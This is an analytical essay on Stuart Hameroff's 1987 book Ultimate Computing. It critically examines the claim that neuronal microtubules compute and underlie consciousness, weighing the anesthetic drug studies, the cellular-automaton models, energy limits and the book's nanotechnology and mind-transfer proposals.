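# Stuart Hameroff's Ultimate Computing (1987): microtubules, nanotechnology and machine minds

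## The book and its case for looking inside the neuron

*Ultimate Computing: Biomolecular Consciousness and NanoTechnology* (1987) is a book by Stuart Hameroff, an anesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, about the physical basis of consciousness and the future of computing. Most theories of the brain treat the neuron, or nerve cell, as the basic unit, and hold that mental life somehow arises from the signals neurons send one another across junctions called synapses. Hameroff argued that protein filaments inside each neuron process information, that consciousness has its roots there, and that a technology working at the same scale might one day merge mind and machine. In the 1990s he and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea into a quantum theory of consciousness known as Orch OR.

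North-Holland, part of the Elsevier group, published the book in August 1987. It has 357 pages, 42 of them bibliography, and its eleven chapters cover an unusually wide range of subjects, including the origin of life, the philosophy of mind, the movements of proteins, anesthesia, viruses and nanotechnology. Hameroff trained in medicine. The University of Arizona's *Biographical Sketch* (2016) lists undergraduate study in chemistry, physics and mathematics, medical school in Philadelphia, and a post in anesthesiology at Tucson from 1977. In the preface he names twelve disciplines that bear on his subject and describes himself as "an expert in none, but a dabbler in all".

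The cytoskeleton is a network of protein filaments that runs through the inside of a cell, gives it shape and moves its contents about. Some of these filaments are microtubules, hollow cylinders about 25 nanometers (billionths of a meter) wide. The wall of a microtubule is a lattice of repeated units of a two-part protein called tubulin. These units assemble themselves into tubes, which can break down into tubulin again. Microtubule-associated proteins, or MAPs, attach to the tubes, affect their stability and can link them into a network. All animal cells have a cytoskeleton, but neurons have a particularly elaborate one. In *Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton*, Hameroff (2022) estimates that there are between ten million and a billion tubulins per cell.

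### The premise

In the preface of *Ultimate Computing*, which the blog Subrealism reposted in 2022, Hameroff states his premise that "the cytoskeleton is the cell's nervous system". He says this implies that the basic levels of cognition in the brain lie within nerve cells and that "cytoskeletal filaments are the roots of consciousness".

He reached this conclusion partly by elimination. DNA and RNA hold a cell's long-term plans and membranes handle events at its surface, but in 1987 the cytoskeleton was the only candidate he could find that might run the interior from moment to moment. It was in the right place, and it moved. The lack of a rival is a weak reason for accepting a candidate, and Hameroff was frank about how little evidence he had. The motions of the cytoskeleton's proteins were too small and too fast for the instruments of the day, so he called the filaments' capacity to control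 the cell "untested".

There is also a gap between the two halves of the premise. Even if the cytoskeleton runs every cell, the premise does not explain why the cytoskeleton of neurons would produce consciousness when that of liver cells presumably does not. Hameroff's later answer is that the filaments in neurons are more prominent, more stable and arranged in a way found nowhere else. That may be so, but it is an extra claim and needs its own evidence.

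### Dividing cells and swimming cells

The idea began in 1972, when Hameroff, then a medical student, spent a summer in a cancer laboratory watching cells divide. Fine strands called spindles pull the chromosomes apart into two matching sets, while small barrel-shaped bodies called centrioles anchor the strands. Both are made of microtubules. If the separation goes wrong, the daughter cells can have abnormal chromosomes, which may lead to cancer. Hameroff (2014), in *Consciousness, Microtubules, & ‘Orch OR’*, recalls that everyone else in the laboratory was fascinated by the chromosomes, while he kept wondering how the spindles and centrioles "knew" where to go.

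Microtubules are clearly necessary for cell division, since drugs that interfere with them stop cancer cells from dividing. But signals from elsewhere in the cell could start and stop their movement, so that they reach the right place at the right time. Cell division therefore supports the claim that microtubules carry out organized work, but leaves open whether they direct it.

The second line of support, which Hameroff presses in his later accounts, is the behavior of single-celled organisms. A paramecium has no synapses, yet it swims nimbly, finds food and mates, avoids predators and, by his account, learns. Hameroff traces this argument to the neuroscientist Charles Sherrington, who wrote of such organisms in 1951 that "of nerve there is no trace, but perhaps the cyto-skeleton might serve".

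The paramecium shows that purposeful behavior does not require synapses, which is hard to explain if a single cell is only a simple switch. But it is weak evidence that the cytoskeleton controls that behavior. A paramecium swims by beating hair-like cilia, which contain microtubules, so microtubules would affect its behavior even if they only propelled it. The example also doesn't show that a brain of billions of connected cells thinks by the same means a single cell uses to control its behavior. Hameroff leaves open whether single-celled organisms like this one are conscious.

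### What anesthetics touch

Anesthesia was the line of argument Hameroff was best placed to pursue, and he gave it its own chapter. An anesthetic gas removes consciousness but spares much other brain activity, so finding out what the gas acts on gives a clue to what consciousness depends on.

The oldest clue to how anesthetics work is the Meyer–Overton correlation. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernst Overton independently compared the potency of about a dozen gases with their other physical properties. They found that the more readily a gas dissolves in something like olive oil, the less of it is needed to anesthetize an animal. The relation holds over many orders of magnitude and for substances with almost nothing chemically in common, from ethers to the inert element xenon. This is strange for a drug, because most drugs act through electrical charge and a close fit with some receptor.

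Researchers first thought that anesthetics worked by dissolving in the fatty membranes of cells. According to Hameroff, Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed in 1982 that anesthetics act directly on proteins. When a protein folds, its water-avoiding parts cluster together, much as oil separates from water, and leave small oily pockets inside the molecule. Anesthetic molecules settle in these pockets, where weak attraction holds them without a chemical bond. The correlation therefore suggests that anesthetics act in oily pockets in proteins, but it doesn't identify which protein, because tubulin is only one of many that have such pockets.

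Hameroff had already wondered in medical school whether the states of tubulin might represent bits of information. When the head of anesthesiology in Tucson learned of this interest, he handed Hameroff a 1968 paper by Allison and Nunn that connected it to anesthesia. They reported that anesthetics make microtubules break down, and that the effect is reversible. As dbfools quotes them in *From the Archives*, Allison and Nunn added that how this leads to unconsciousness "is not yet clear", and they suggested that microtubules might help transmit nerve impulses, a much more modest role than computing.

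Later work supports the claim that anesthetics disturb microtubules, but the timing is a problem for the idea that this disturbance causes unconsciousness. *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia* summarizes experiments on tau, a MAP that helps keep microtubules stable. In mice prone to tau disease, isoflurane, a common anesthetic gas, left tau chemically altered for at least a week, though the mice were awake for nearly all of that time.

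Hameroff ran his own experiment in 1983 with the engineer Richard Watt. They reasoned that the electrons in a protein's oily pockets are mobile, rather like those in a corona discharge, the glow of electrically charged gas around a high-voltage conductor. They built a corona chamber and added anesthetics to it. More potent anesthetics inhibited the discharge more strongly, and they proposed that anesthetics work in the brain by hindering the movement of electrons. The experiment was ingenious, but the chamber contained no protein, so it showed only that the effect on the discharge, like solubility in olive oil, correlates with potency. Hameroff concedes that it left open which proteins are involved and what electron mobility has to do with consciousness.

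### The colchicine objection

In 1995, the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland argued that if consciousness depends on microtubules, a drug that destroys them should abolish it. Colchicine, a treatment for gout, breaks down microtubules, but people who take it do not lose consciousness. Grush and Churchland were criticizing Orch OR, but their objection applies equally to the premise of Hameroff's 1987 book, because it depends only on whether microtubules are necessary for consciousness, not on how they work.

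Penrose and Hameroff replied the same year that the arguments were "highly misleading" and in part factually wrong. Hameroff's answer on colchicine had three parts:

1. Colchicine does not cross from the blood into the brain, so it never reaches the microtubules in question.
2. It acts only on microtubules that are going through cycles of assembly and disassembly, and those in neurons are uniquely stable.
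3. When researchers injected it directly into the brains of mice, the animals suffered profound impairment.

If the first part is right, it is enough to answer the objection about gout patients, because a drug that stays out of the brain cannot show what the brain can do without. The other two parts are harder to reconcile. If neuronal microtubules are too stable for colchicine to affect, it is unclear why an injection should do such damage, since it could not do so by destroying them. Perhaps some neuronal microtubules are stable and others are not, but then we would need to know which ones matter for consciousness. Impairment could also mean many things. Microtubules carry materials along the length of a neuron, so a brain without them would presumably work badly on any theory.

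Neither side changed the other's views much. Churchland later applauded the boldness of Penrose and Hameroff, but in *Does consciousness emerge from quantum processes?* preferred to "pin my explanatory hopes on cognitive neuroscience".

### Epothilone B

A more informative drug test came almost thirty years later. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested epothilone B, a cancer drug that does enter the brain. It binds to microtubules and stabilizes them, the opposite of what colchicine does. If isoflurane causes unconsciousness partly by acting on microtubules, a drug that stabilizes them might interfere with that effect.

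The team, at Wellesley College in Massachusetts, exposed eight male rats to 4% isoflurane and timed how long each took to lose the righting reflex, the usual stand-in for consciousness in rodents. An experimenter turns the rat on its back and counts it as unconscious if it cannot get all four paws down again within 30 seconds. Each rat had three to six sessions with dummy injections, then a dose of epothilone B (0.75 milligrams per kilogram of body weight), then eight to eleven more sessions. Two rats later had a second dose. The experimenters who timed the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

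After receiving the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness (95% confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds, p = 0.0016). Seven of the eight rats took longer. The standardized difference (Cohen's d) was 1.9, which is large by the usual conventions.

The study's weak point is that every rat had its drug sessions last, and no parallel group went through the same schedule without the drug. Rats can grow tolerant of isoflurane, so repeated exposure alone might have caused the delay. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds, based on a drift of 2.5 seconds a day over 16 days. They consider even that estimate generous, because the drift did not differ significantly from zero.

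Other figures in their paper make the allowance for tolerance look less generous. Four rats that never received epothilone B, tested every two or three days after a long break, slowed by 4.5 seconds a day, or 72 seconds over the same 16 days, which is more than the whole effect. The comparison is rough, since these rats were older and had each already had about sixteen sessions, and another way of estimating their drift gave a decline. Still, the margin is thin. When the team left out eight outlying measurements, the drug's effect remained significant, but its confidence interval dropped to between 13 and 43 seconds, which is about the size of the allowance. It seems fair to call the result suggestive and to want a control group.

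A study of mice the following year had control groups, and its results do not match those from the rats. Li, You and colleagues (2025), in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, gave groups of eleven or twelve mice one of four drugs, or saline, for two to five weeks. They then raised the isoflurane step by step and worked out the concentration at which half the mice lost the righting reflex, with a lower concentration meaning greater sensitivity.

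| Drug | Action on microtubules | Isoflurane concentration (%) | With saline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | stabilizes | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Paclitaxel | stabilizes | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Vinblastine | destabilizes | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Morphine | indirect | 1.16 | 0.97 |

Epothilone D is a close relative of the drug in the rat study, and it also reaches the brain. If stabilizing microtubules makes animals harder to anesthetize, epothilone D should have had that effect on the mice, but it made them easier to anesthetize. Vinblastine, which breaks microtubules down, had almost exactly the same effect. Of the three cancer drugs, only paclitaxel made the mice more resistant, as in the rat study, and only slightly. Morphine increased resistance more, but it also acts on opioid receptors, so its effect may not involve microtubules. Li and colleagues suggest that the cancer drugs bind to tubulin in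 different ways, which may explain the pattern but also means that knowing a drug stabilizes microtubules is not enough to predict its effect. The protocols also differed. The mice received repeated doses over weeks, while most of the rats received one dose, and the control mice received plain saline without the solvents that carried some of the drugs.

Michael Wiest, who led the rat study, nevertheless counts the mouse results as support. In *Conscious active inference II*, Wiest and Puniani (2025) write that the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" that drugs acting on microtubules interact with isoflurane. The study did confirm the claim when it is worded that loosely. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, go further and say that Li and colleagues "broadly replicated" the rat effects, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for epothilone D. They also recommend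 preregistered studies with enough animals in independent laboratories, which is sounder.

### Affecting consciousness and computing

If such studies showed that isoflurane works partly through microtubules, they would confirm Hameroff's claim that microtubules affect consciousness, but not his claim that they compute. Oxygen affects consciousness too, since people pass out within seconds when the brain's supply is cut off, but nobody thinks that oxygen processes information.

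The same applies to other targets of the gas. In *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice*, Kanaya and colleagues (2025) studied a channel that releases calcium inside cells. They found that changing a single amino acid made the channel insensitive to isoflurane, and mice with the altered channel resisted the anesthetic. This is the same kind of evidence as the rat result, and arguably cleaner, because it isolates one site on one protein. It shows that the channel contributes to anesthesia, but nobody has concluded that calcium channels are the roots of consciousness.

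Microtubules could also play a role in anesthesia without computing anything. Khan and colleagues note that an anesthetic that binds to microtubules could impair transport within the neuron, which could weaken the synapses and quiet the brain. They doubt that this happens, since experiments so far trace isoflurane's effect on synapses to other proteins and to mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. They also point out that theories placing consciousness in microtubules predicted an effect on anesthesia, whereas conventional theories made no prediction about microtubules. The microtubule theories deserve some credit for that. But a lack of evidence for the transport explanation is not evidence for computation, and none of the drug experiments examined whether one tubulin passes information to the next. For that, Hameroff relied on a model in which each tubulin changes its state according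 to the states of its neighbors.

In *Re: Hameroff's book* (1990), Ashley Aitken of the University of New South Wales posted to an online nanotechnology group a review written in December 1988 for the *Australian Computer Journal*. Aitken had enjoyed the book more than expected and praised its survey of the philosophy of mind and its extensive references, but found the discussion of protein movements "over-cooked". Aitken also wrote that calling the book speculative "would be an under-statement" and that it belonged "on the magazine rack, not the book shelf". In the posting, Aitken added that there was little evidence for any of the hypotheses and, as someone who worked on simulating brains, hoped there never would be, because the neurons were already hard enough to simulate.

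## How the book's microtubules were supposed to compute

The information processing in *Ultimate Computing* was entirely classical, as Hameroff explains in the Lifeboat Foundation's *A lifeboat for consciousness* (2009), meaning that each unit is in one definite state at a time, as in an ordinary computer. The model's technical details come from papers his group published between 1982 and 1990, and from his later accounts.

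Hameroff and Richard Watt made a first attempt to explain how microtubules might compute in *Information processing in microtubules* (1982). They compared a microtubule to a Boolean switching matrix, a grid of on–off switches whose settings combine by logical rules such as "and" and "or". They also compared it to transistor circuits, magnetic bubble memory and holograms. These work in very different ways, so the comparisons read more like a list of possibilities than a mechanism. The basic idea was not wholly new. According to Hameroff and Penrose's *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*, Roth and Pihlaja had suggested in 1977 that patterns of tubulin shapes represent information.

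Two years later, *Cellular automata in cytoskeletal lattices* (Smith, Watt and Hameroff, 1984) proposed a definite mechanism, treating the microtubule as a cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a grid of units, each in one of a few states. At every tick of a shared clock, each unit updates its state by a fixed rule that depends on its neighbors. In the best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life, each unit is either dead or alive. Its simple rules produce varied behavior, including "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid. Some cellular automata, including the Game of Life, can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

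### The grid, the bit and the clock

The grid is the microtubule's wall. Tubulins stack end to end in columns, and usually 13 columns side by side form the wall. Neighboring columns are slightly offset, which gives a skewed hexagonal pattern. So in the model each tubulin has six neighbors: one above, one below and two on each side.

Each tubulin's state is one bit. A tubulin is 8 nanometers long and has two halves, called alpha and beta. In the model, the halves share a mobile electron, and the tubulin is in the alpha or the beta state depending on which half the electron is nearer to. Moving the electron also changes the tubulin's dipole, the separation between its positive and negative charge. Hameroff's group assumed that the protein's shape changes too.

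Little evidence supported that last assumption. Experimenters had seen one half of a tubulin swing 27 degrees out of line, but only in single chains of tubulin. Hameroff, Nip and colleagues (2002) concede in *Conduction pathways in microtubules, biological quantum computation, and consciousness* that nobody knew whether this happens in an intact microtubule, where the surrounding tubulins might prevent it.

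The group based the clock on the work of the physicist Herbert Fröhlich. From 1968 he proposed that dipoles in biological molecules will oscillate together if they share an electric field and are supplied with energy. He expected a frequency between 10⁹ and 10¹¹ cycles per second, the range in which proteins make many of the movements they need to function. Fröhlich had mainly considered proteins in cell membranes. Hameroff recalls in his 2014 memoir that he convinced Fröhlich, when they met in Stuttgart in 1986, that microtubules were worthy candidates too.

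The model depends heavily on this clock. In *An Assessment of the Information Processing Capabilities of Neuronal Microtubules*, a physics thesis with thanks to Hameroff for his comments, Craddock (2008) warns that the way an automaton's units are updated can profoundly change its behavior. Updating every unit at once suits a system with a global clock, but without evidence of one, updating units individually is more realistic. In Craddock's simulations, the complex patterns best suited to computing appear among the examples with simultaneous updating, while the example with individual updating is chaotic.

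### One tick, worked by hand

At each tick, the electrons in the six neighbors push on the electron in the middle, which goes to whichever half the push favors. Hameroff and colleagues give the net force as:

f = (e² / 4πε) × Σ (yᵢ / rᵢ³)

Here e is the charge of an electron and ε is the permittivity of the protein, a measure of how much the protein weakens electric forces. The distance to neighbor i is r, and y is the part of that distance that runs along the column. The sum covers all six neighbors. As Craddock describes the 1984 rule, a positive total puts the tubulin in the alpha state and a negative total puts it in beta.

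This illustrative example simplifies the geometry, and its numbers do not come from the papers. Suppose the columns are 5 nanometers apart and the side neighbors sit 4 nanometers higher or lower than the middle tubulin. Each electron is 2 nanometers above the center of its tubulin in the alpha state and 2 nanometers below it in beta. Electrons repel each other, so an electron below the middle tubulin pushes that tubulin's electron up toward alpha, and y is positive in this case. The middle tubulin starts in beta.

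| Neighbor | State | y (nm) | r (nm) | 1,000 × y/r³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above | alpha | −10 | 10 | −10.0 |
| Below | alpha | +6 | 6 | +27.8 |
| Upper left | beta | −2 | 5.4 | −12.8 |
| Upper right | beta | −2 | 5.4 | −12.8 |
| Lower left | beta | +6 | 7.8 | +12.6 |
| Lower right | beta | +6 | 7.8 | +12.6 |

The total is +17.4, so the tubulin switches to alpha. If the neighbor above had been in beta, its contribution would have been −27.8 and the total −0.4, leaving the tubulin in beta. Only the sign of the total matters, so −0.4 has the same effect as a large negative total.

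Real molecules are also subject to heat. In the example, the alpha position has a slightly lower energy than beta. Craddock considers values of 2 to 10 for tubulin's dielectric constant, the factor by which the protein weakens electric forces. The energy difference is about two and a half times the typical thermal energy at body temperature if the constant is 2, but only about half the thermal energy if it is 10. At thermal equilibrium, the tubulin would therefore be in the wrong state, beta, between 7% and 37% of the time. The surrounding salt water, which the example leaves out, would weaken the forces further. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that a rule without randomness describes such a small electrical switch poorly.

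### Gliders and learning

In the 1984 simulations, nearly every tubulin started in the beta state, with a few in alpha. Some of the resulting patterns were stable, some oscillated, and some, called gliders, traveled along the tube at one tubulin per tick. With ticks of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹¹ seconds, gliders would move at 8 to 800 meters per second. Hameroff and colleagues call this consistent with the speed of nerve impulses, though a range this wide would also match the speeds of many other things. They suggest that gliders could carry signals that regulate the strength of synapses, or mark the places where MAPs attach.

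A revised version followed at a Los Alamos workshop in September 1987, the month after the book came out. *Molecular Automata in Microtubules* (Hameroff, Rasmussen and Månsson, 1987) added a threshold that the force had to exceed before a tubulin would switch. According to Craddock, the threshold stood for temperature, acidity, voltage and other influences. It keeps tiny imbalances from switching a tubulin, but a fixed threshold doesn't reproduce the random effects of heat. In some runs, the team fed random states into one end of the tube and saw traveling waves and gliders form, which they took as a sign that real microtubules might process signals.

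The group then modeled networks of linked microtubules. In *Emergent computation in microtubule model networks* (Rasmussen, Karampurwala and colleagues, 1989), MAPs connect parallel microtubules and can also bring in chemical signals from the cell membrane. *Adaptive behavior in sub-neural microtubule automata* (Hameroff, Karampurwala and Rasmussen, 1990) reports that such networks can learn and form associations.

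In the 1990 version, according to Craddock, the researchers put input patterns into two microtubules and counted the positions where the output differed from the one they wanted. They tried a single MAP link in random places, kept the one that gave the fewest errors, and added more links the same way until the result was good enough. They then repeated this with a second set of patterns and checked that the network still handled the first. Pairs of microtubules learned two patterns this way and could associate similar patterns with them.

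This is a real result about the simulation, but a program outside the simulated microtubules did much of the work. It had the right answer, scored every attempt and selected which links to keep. A neuron would need something to do the same job, and the model doesn't provide it. Hameroff later called the procedure "unsupervised learning", which is hard to reconcile with checking every output against a desired one.

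The simulations also don't show that tubulin follows the rule. In the thesis, Craddock calls the 1984 rules and patterns "somewhat arbitrary" but accepts that they show such processing to be feasible. The early models used the A-lattice, but evidence from the 1990s pointed to a different arrangement in living cells, the B-lattice. In 2000 Campbell ran the model on the B-lattice, with eight neighbors for most tubulins and seven along a seam where the pattern breaks. The patterns changed shape but the same types of behavior appeared, and Craddock reports the conclusion that the kind of lattice doesn't affect a microtubule's ability to process information. The result could equally mean that automata of this sort produce such patterns easily, in which case finding them reveals little about microtubules.

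### How many operations a second?

Hameroff's most striking claim for the model was that the microtubules in a single neuron might perform 10¹⁶ operations a second. He was replying to AI researchers who, as he tells it, estimated the same capacity for the whole brain by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ synapses each and 10² switches a second. They expected a computer of that capacity to do whatever brains do, consciousness included. Hameroff's figure would raise the brain's capacity to 10²⁷ operations a second. He says this made him unpopular with AI researchers.

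The gap is a factor of 10¹¹, or about 37 doublings. If computing capacity doubled every 18 to 24 months, the traditional pace of Moore's law, closing the gap would take 55 to 73 years.

The numbers behind these estimates change from one account to the next. For the conventional estimate, Hameroff (1998), in *Quantum computation in brain microtubules?*, uses 10³ switches a second, which gives 10¹⁷ for the brain. Craddock also assumes 10⁴ synapses per neuron and gets 10¹⁸. The microtubule estimates vary more:

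| Account | Tubulins per neuron | Switches per second | Operations per neuron | Operations per brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hameroff, 1998 | 10⁷ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| Lifeboat Foundation, 2009 | 10⁷ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| Hameroff, 2014 | 10⁹ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁷ |

The 2009 figure for the brain is the figure per neuron multiplied by 10¹¹ neurons. Hameroff lowered the switching rate that year because newer evidence pointed to collective vibrations every 10⁻⁷ seconds, rather than every 10⁻⁹ seconds as the group had assumed. By 2014 he was using a hundred times as many tubulins per neuron, which restored the earlier total. The last chapter of the 1987 book describes a machine that could receive a mind, using figures of 10¹⁵ tubulins that each change state 10⁹ times a second, or 10²⁴ changes a second in all. This total is a thousandth of the later figure for the brain.

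Better measurements could settle how many tubulins there are and how fast they switch, but not whether the switching is useful. All these products count opportunities to change state, so a tubulin that stays in the beta state counts as performing an operation at every tick, and so does one that flips at random because of heat. The estimates for synapses are rough in the same way, but abundant evidence shows that synapses carry signals that affect what an animal does.

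In the 1998 paper, Hameroff puts a typical cell at about 10⁷ tubulins and suggests that the resulting capacity, 10¹⁶ operations a second, could account for the behavior of the paramecium, his favorite example. But the AI researchers allowed no more than that for an entire human brain. Either a paramecium uses as much computing power as a person for behavior such as swimming around obstacles, or most of those operations do nothing useful. In the second case, there is no reason to credit a neuron with the full number either. Hameroff says in the same paper that even a vast increase in computational complexity would not by itself solve the difficult problems of consciousness.

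### Trouble with the clock

Physicists questioned Fröhlich coherence early on. Hameroff's 1994 article *Quantum Coherence in Microtubules* notes that Clarke had doubted it was feasible, based on an analysis of a layered sheet of dipoles. Hameroff answered that ordered water and the cylindrical shape of microtubules made it more likely.

The chemist Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues published a more detailed criticism in 2009. They distinguished weak, strong and coherent forms of Fröhlich's effect. They thought the weak form, in which vibrations could change the rates of chemical reactions, was possible in living things. The coherent form would concentrate an enormous amount of energy in a single quantum state, and they concluded that it was far too fragile to exist in a cell. Hameroff and Penrose replied that the team had modeled a microtubule as a single chain of tubulins, and that simulations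 of a two-dimensional lattice gave more favorable results.

Reimers and colleagues were attacking Orch OR, which needs quantum coherence, but their objection also matters for the book. Its clock was Fröhlich coherence, which Hameroff says he realized only years later was a quantum effect. The 1987 model needs only a regular beat, and an ordinary vibration could supply one. But if the coherent form is impossible, something else has to synchronize the tubulins, and showing that a weak vibration is possible doesn't show that it would synchronize them.

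The slower clock that Hameroff adopted in 2009 also removes the agreement between the speed of gliders and the speed of nerve impulses. A glider that moves 8 nanometers every 10⁻⁷ seconds travels at 8 centimeters per second. That would take it across a cell body in under a millisecond, but even the slowest nerve fibers conduct faster, at around half a meter per second.

### Heat and the flexing protein

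Also in 2009, Laura McKemmish, Reimers and colleagues examined the claim that tubulins switch by changing shape. They argued that a large shape change would require the tubulin to break down GTP, the fuel molecule it carries, and that doing so repeatedly would use too much energy and release too much heat.

Breaking down one molecule of GTP releases about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. If each switch used one molecule, the brain would need roughly 80 million watts to make 10²⁷ switches a second, but it runs on about 20 watts.

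In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose agreed that flexing on this scale would take too much energy and produce too much heat. They replied that the tubulins did not need to flex, because the orientation of a dipole could represent the bit with little or no change in the protein's shape.

The force rule of the 1980s could still work after this change, since it uses only the positions of electrons. But the shape changes also connected the computation to the rest of the cell. A protein's function depends on its shape, so a tubulin that flexed could plausibly affect which MAPs attach to it or how materials move along the tube. If only the dipole changes, the model needs another way for a pattern of bits to affect the cell.

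A classical version with the same capacity would still have an energy problem even without the flexing. If the brain spent its entire 20 watts on 10²⁷ switches a second, each switch could lose only 2 × 10⁻²⁶ joules as heat, about one part in 200,000 of the thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature. At the slower rate of 2009, the limit would be one part in 2,000. Such efficient switches are physically possible in principle, but it would be remarkable to find them in warm, wet proteins that also have to hold their states against thermal noise.

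### Electrodes on a microtubule

The most direct experimental support comes from Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan. In 2013 Satyajit Sahu, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues reported that a single microtubule from brain tissue could act as a memory switch. They used a scanning tunneling microscope, which measures the tiny current between a sharp tip and a sample. According to the summary in *Cell Responsiveness to Physical Energies*, one microtubule could store and process about 500 distinct bits, with a resolution of 2 picoamperes (trillionths of an ampere).

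The word "bits" may be misleading here. The experiment concerned switching between many levels of current, and if 500 is the number of levels the team could tell apart, the microtubule stored one of 500 values, or about nine bits. In Hameroff's model, a microtubule one micrometer long would hold about 1,600 bits, one for each tubulin. The experiment's memory was also in the conducting state of the whole tube, whereas the model's is in a lattice of separate tubulins that respond to their neighbors.

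*Mechanotransduction, cellular biophotonic activity, and signaling patterns for tissue regeneration* also reports the memory effect, and adds that tubulin's electrical and mechanical vibrations coincide at a megahertz frequency. That fits the slower clock Hameroff adopted in 2009 better than the gigahertz clock of the 1980s. Both reviews rely on the original measurement for the memory claim, which is unusual enough to need confirmation from an independent laboratory.

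Other experiments support the more modest claim that microtubules carry signals. Hameroff and colleagues list a 1985 experiment by Vassilev and others in which a bridge of microtubules passed an electrical change from one membrane to another, and a 1997 study in which microtubules transmitted mechanical signals to the cell nucleus. These results suggest that microtubules are more than scaffolding, but they don't show that microtubules compute, since a copper wire also carries signals without computing.

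Recent work has added more to the theory than to the evidence. *On the potential of microtubules for scalable quantum computation*, a theoretical paper from 2025, proposes that MAPs act like logic gates and that the dipole states of tubulin store information, though its model is quantum, unlike the book's classical one. It also proposes experiments. The decisive experiment for the book's version would be to put one tubulin into a known state and see whether its neighbors respond as the force rule predicts. Neither the memory measurements nor the signaling experiments did this.

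## Nanotechnology and moving a mind into a machine

In 1987 no instrument could test whether one tubulin responds to another, but Hameroff expected nanotechnology to provide one. In the preface, as Subrealism reposted it, he writes that nanotechnology would first show whether the cytoskeleton processes information. If it does, the technology would then monitor and decode that information and connect it to machines, which might lead to the "merger of mind and machine" that he calls ultimate computing.

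### What nanotechnology meant in 1987

Enthusiasts in the 1980s used "nanotechnology" to mean building machines out of individual atoms and molecules, though the term now also covers ordinary products such as sunscreen. In *Scanning tunnelling engineering*, Schneiker, Hameroff and colleagues (1988) credit Taniguchi with coining the word in 1974 and the physicist Richard Feynman with the idea.

In his 1959 talk *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) asked how small things could be made within the laws of physics. He estimated that all the books in the world held about 10¹⁵ bits, which at 100 atoms per bit would fit into a speck of dust just visible to the eye. He also wanted computers with wires 10 to 100 atoms thick. One of his suggestions for building at this scale was to use mechanical hands to make smaller hands, which would then make even smaller ones.

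Assembling anything large one atom at a time would take far too long unless the machines doing it could copy themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann had analyzed designs for self-copying machines in the 1940s and early 1950s (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler combined self-copying with atomic-scale assembly. He imagined "replicating assemblers" that would build products from molecules and also build more assemblers.

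These machines existed only on paper, but the scanning tunneling microscope had already been built, and Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer shared the 1986 Nobel Prize in Physics for it. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (1986), the instrument's needle ends in a single atom and passes about a nanometer above a surface. The current across the gap varies strongly with distance, so the instrument can use it to keep the needle at a constant height above the surface. As the needle rises and falls, its movements map the surface atom by atom.

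Most of the book's material on nanotechnology came from Conrad Schneiker, a graduate in engineering mathematics who worked as Hameroff's research assistant from 1985 to 1987. Toumey (2008), in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, quotes Hameroff acknowledging this in the book. The two men had planned a longer book with a third author, but they split up the work, and Schneiker's own 215-page manuscript was never published.

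Schneiker's main idea was that the microscope's needle could move atoms as well as detect them, which would replace Feynman's series of ever-smaller mechanical hands with a single step. Toumey found that Schneiker had proposed this in an unpublished paper of February 1985, nearly two years before a team at Bell Labs reported depositing matter on a germanium surface. Binnig and Rohrer cited an unpublished paper by Hameroff, Schneiker and others in their Nobel speech. But Schneiker did not explain in detail how the needle would move atoms, and Dieter Pohl, who hosted him at IBM in Zurich, recalled that most of his ideas were "too futuristic for real research".

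He was right about atoms, but a working microtubule is a much harder target. The microscope could distinguish details 0.2 nanometers apart, a fortieth of a tubulin's length, so its resolution was ample, but it was too slow. To scan all 1,600 or so tubulins in a micrometer of microtubule within one tick of the model's clock, 10⁻⁹ seconds, the needle would have to travel at about 13 kilometers per second.

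It would make more sense to use two stationary needles, one to disturb a tubulin and one to watch its neighbor. Schneiker and colleagues discussed designs for a two-needle microscope in 1988. Even then, at a typical current of one nanoampere, only about six electrons cross the gap in a nanosecond, which is very little to base a reading on. The current also needs interpreting. Feynman's son Carl told Toumey that when he and his father went to see one of these microscopes, his father objected that they could be sure only of seeing variations in conductivity, which might or might not be atoms. A researcher watching a tubulin would likewise have to show that a change in current meant a change from alpha to beta.

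### Reading the mind

The book's last chapter, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, is a few paragraphs long. Hameroff supposes that the cytoskeleton holds the roots of consciousness and imagines what nanotechnology could then do. He admits, "Yes, this is science fiction", and adds that the future will probably not turn out precisely as he suggests. The plan is still useful because it shows how much moving a mind would require if his premise were true.

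The first step is to read the mind through a small window at the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe. Hameroff says he chose this site because memories enter there and because electromagnetic radiation from outside the skull penetrates there most easily and harmlessly. The claim about radiation is doubtful, because the hippocampus lies several centimeters beneath the scalp.

The first reason holds for new memories, but the case of Henry Molaison shows its limits. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of both his hippocampi to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, yet he remained conscious and kept many memories of his earlier life. A good deal of his mind must have been elsewhere in the brain, and Hameroff doesn't explain how a window at the hippocampus would reach it. The window would be more useful if the brain stored information like a hologram,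 in which every fragment contains a blurred version of the whole picture. Hameroff and Watt had compared microtubules to holograms in 1982, but Hameroff does not make that argument here, and a small fragment of a hologram gives a poor picture.

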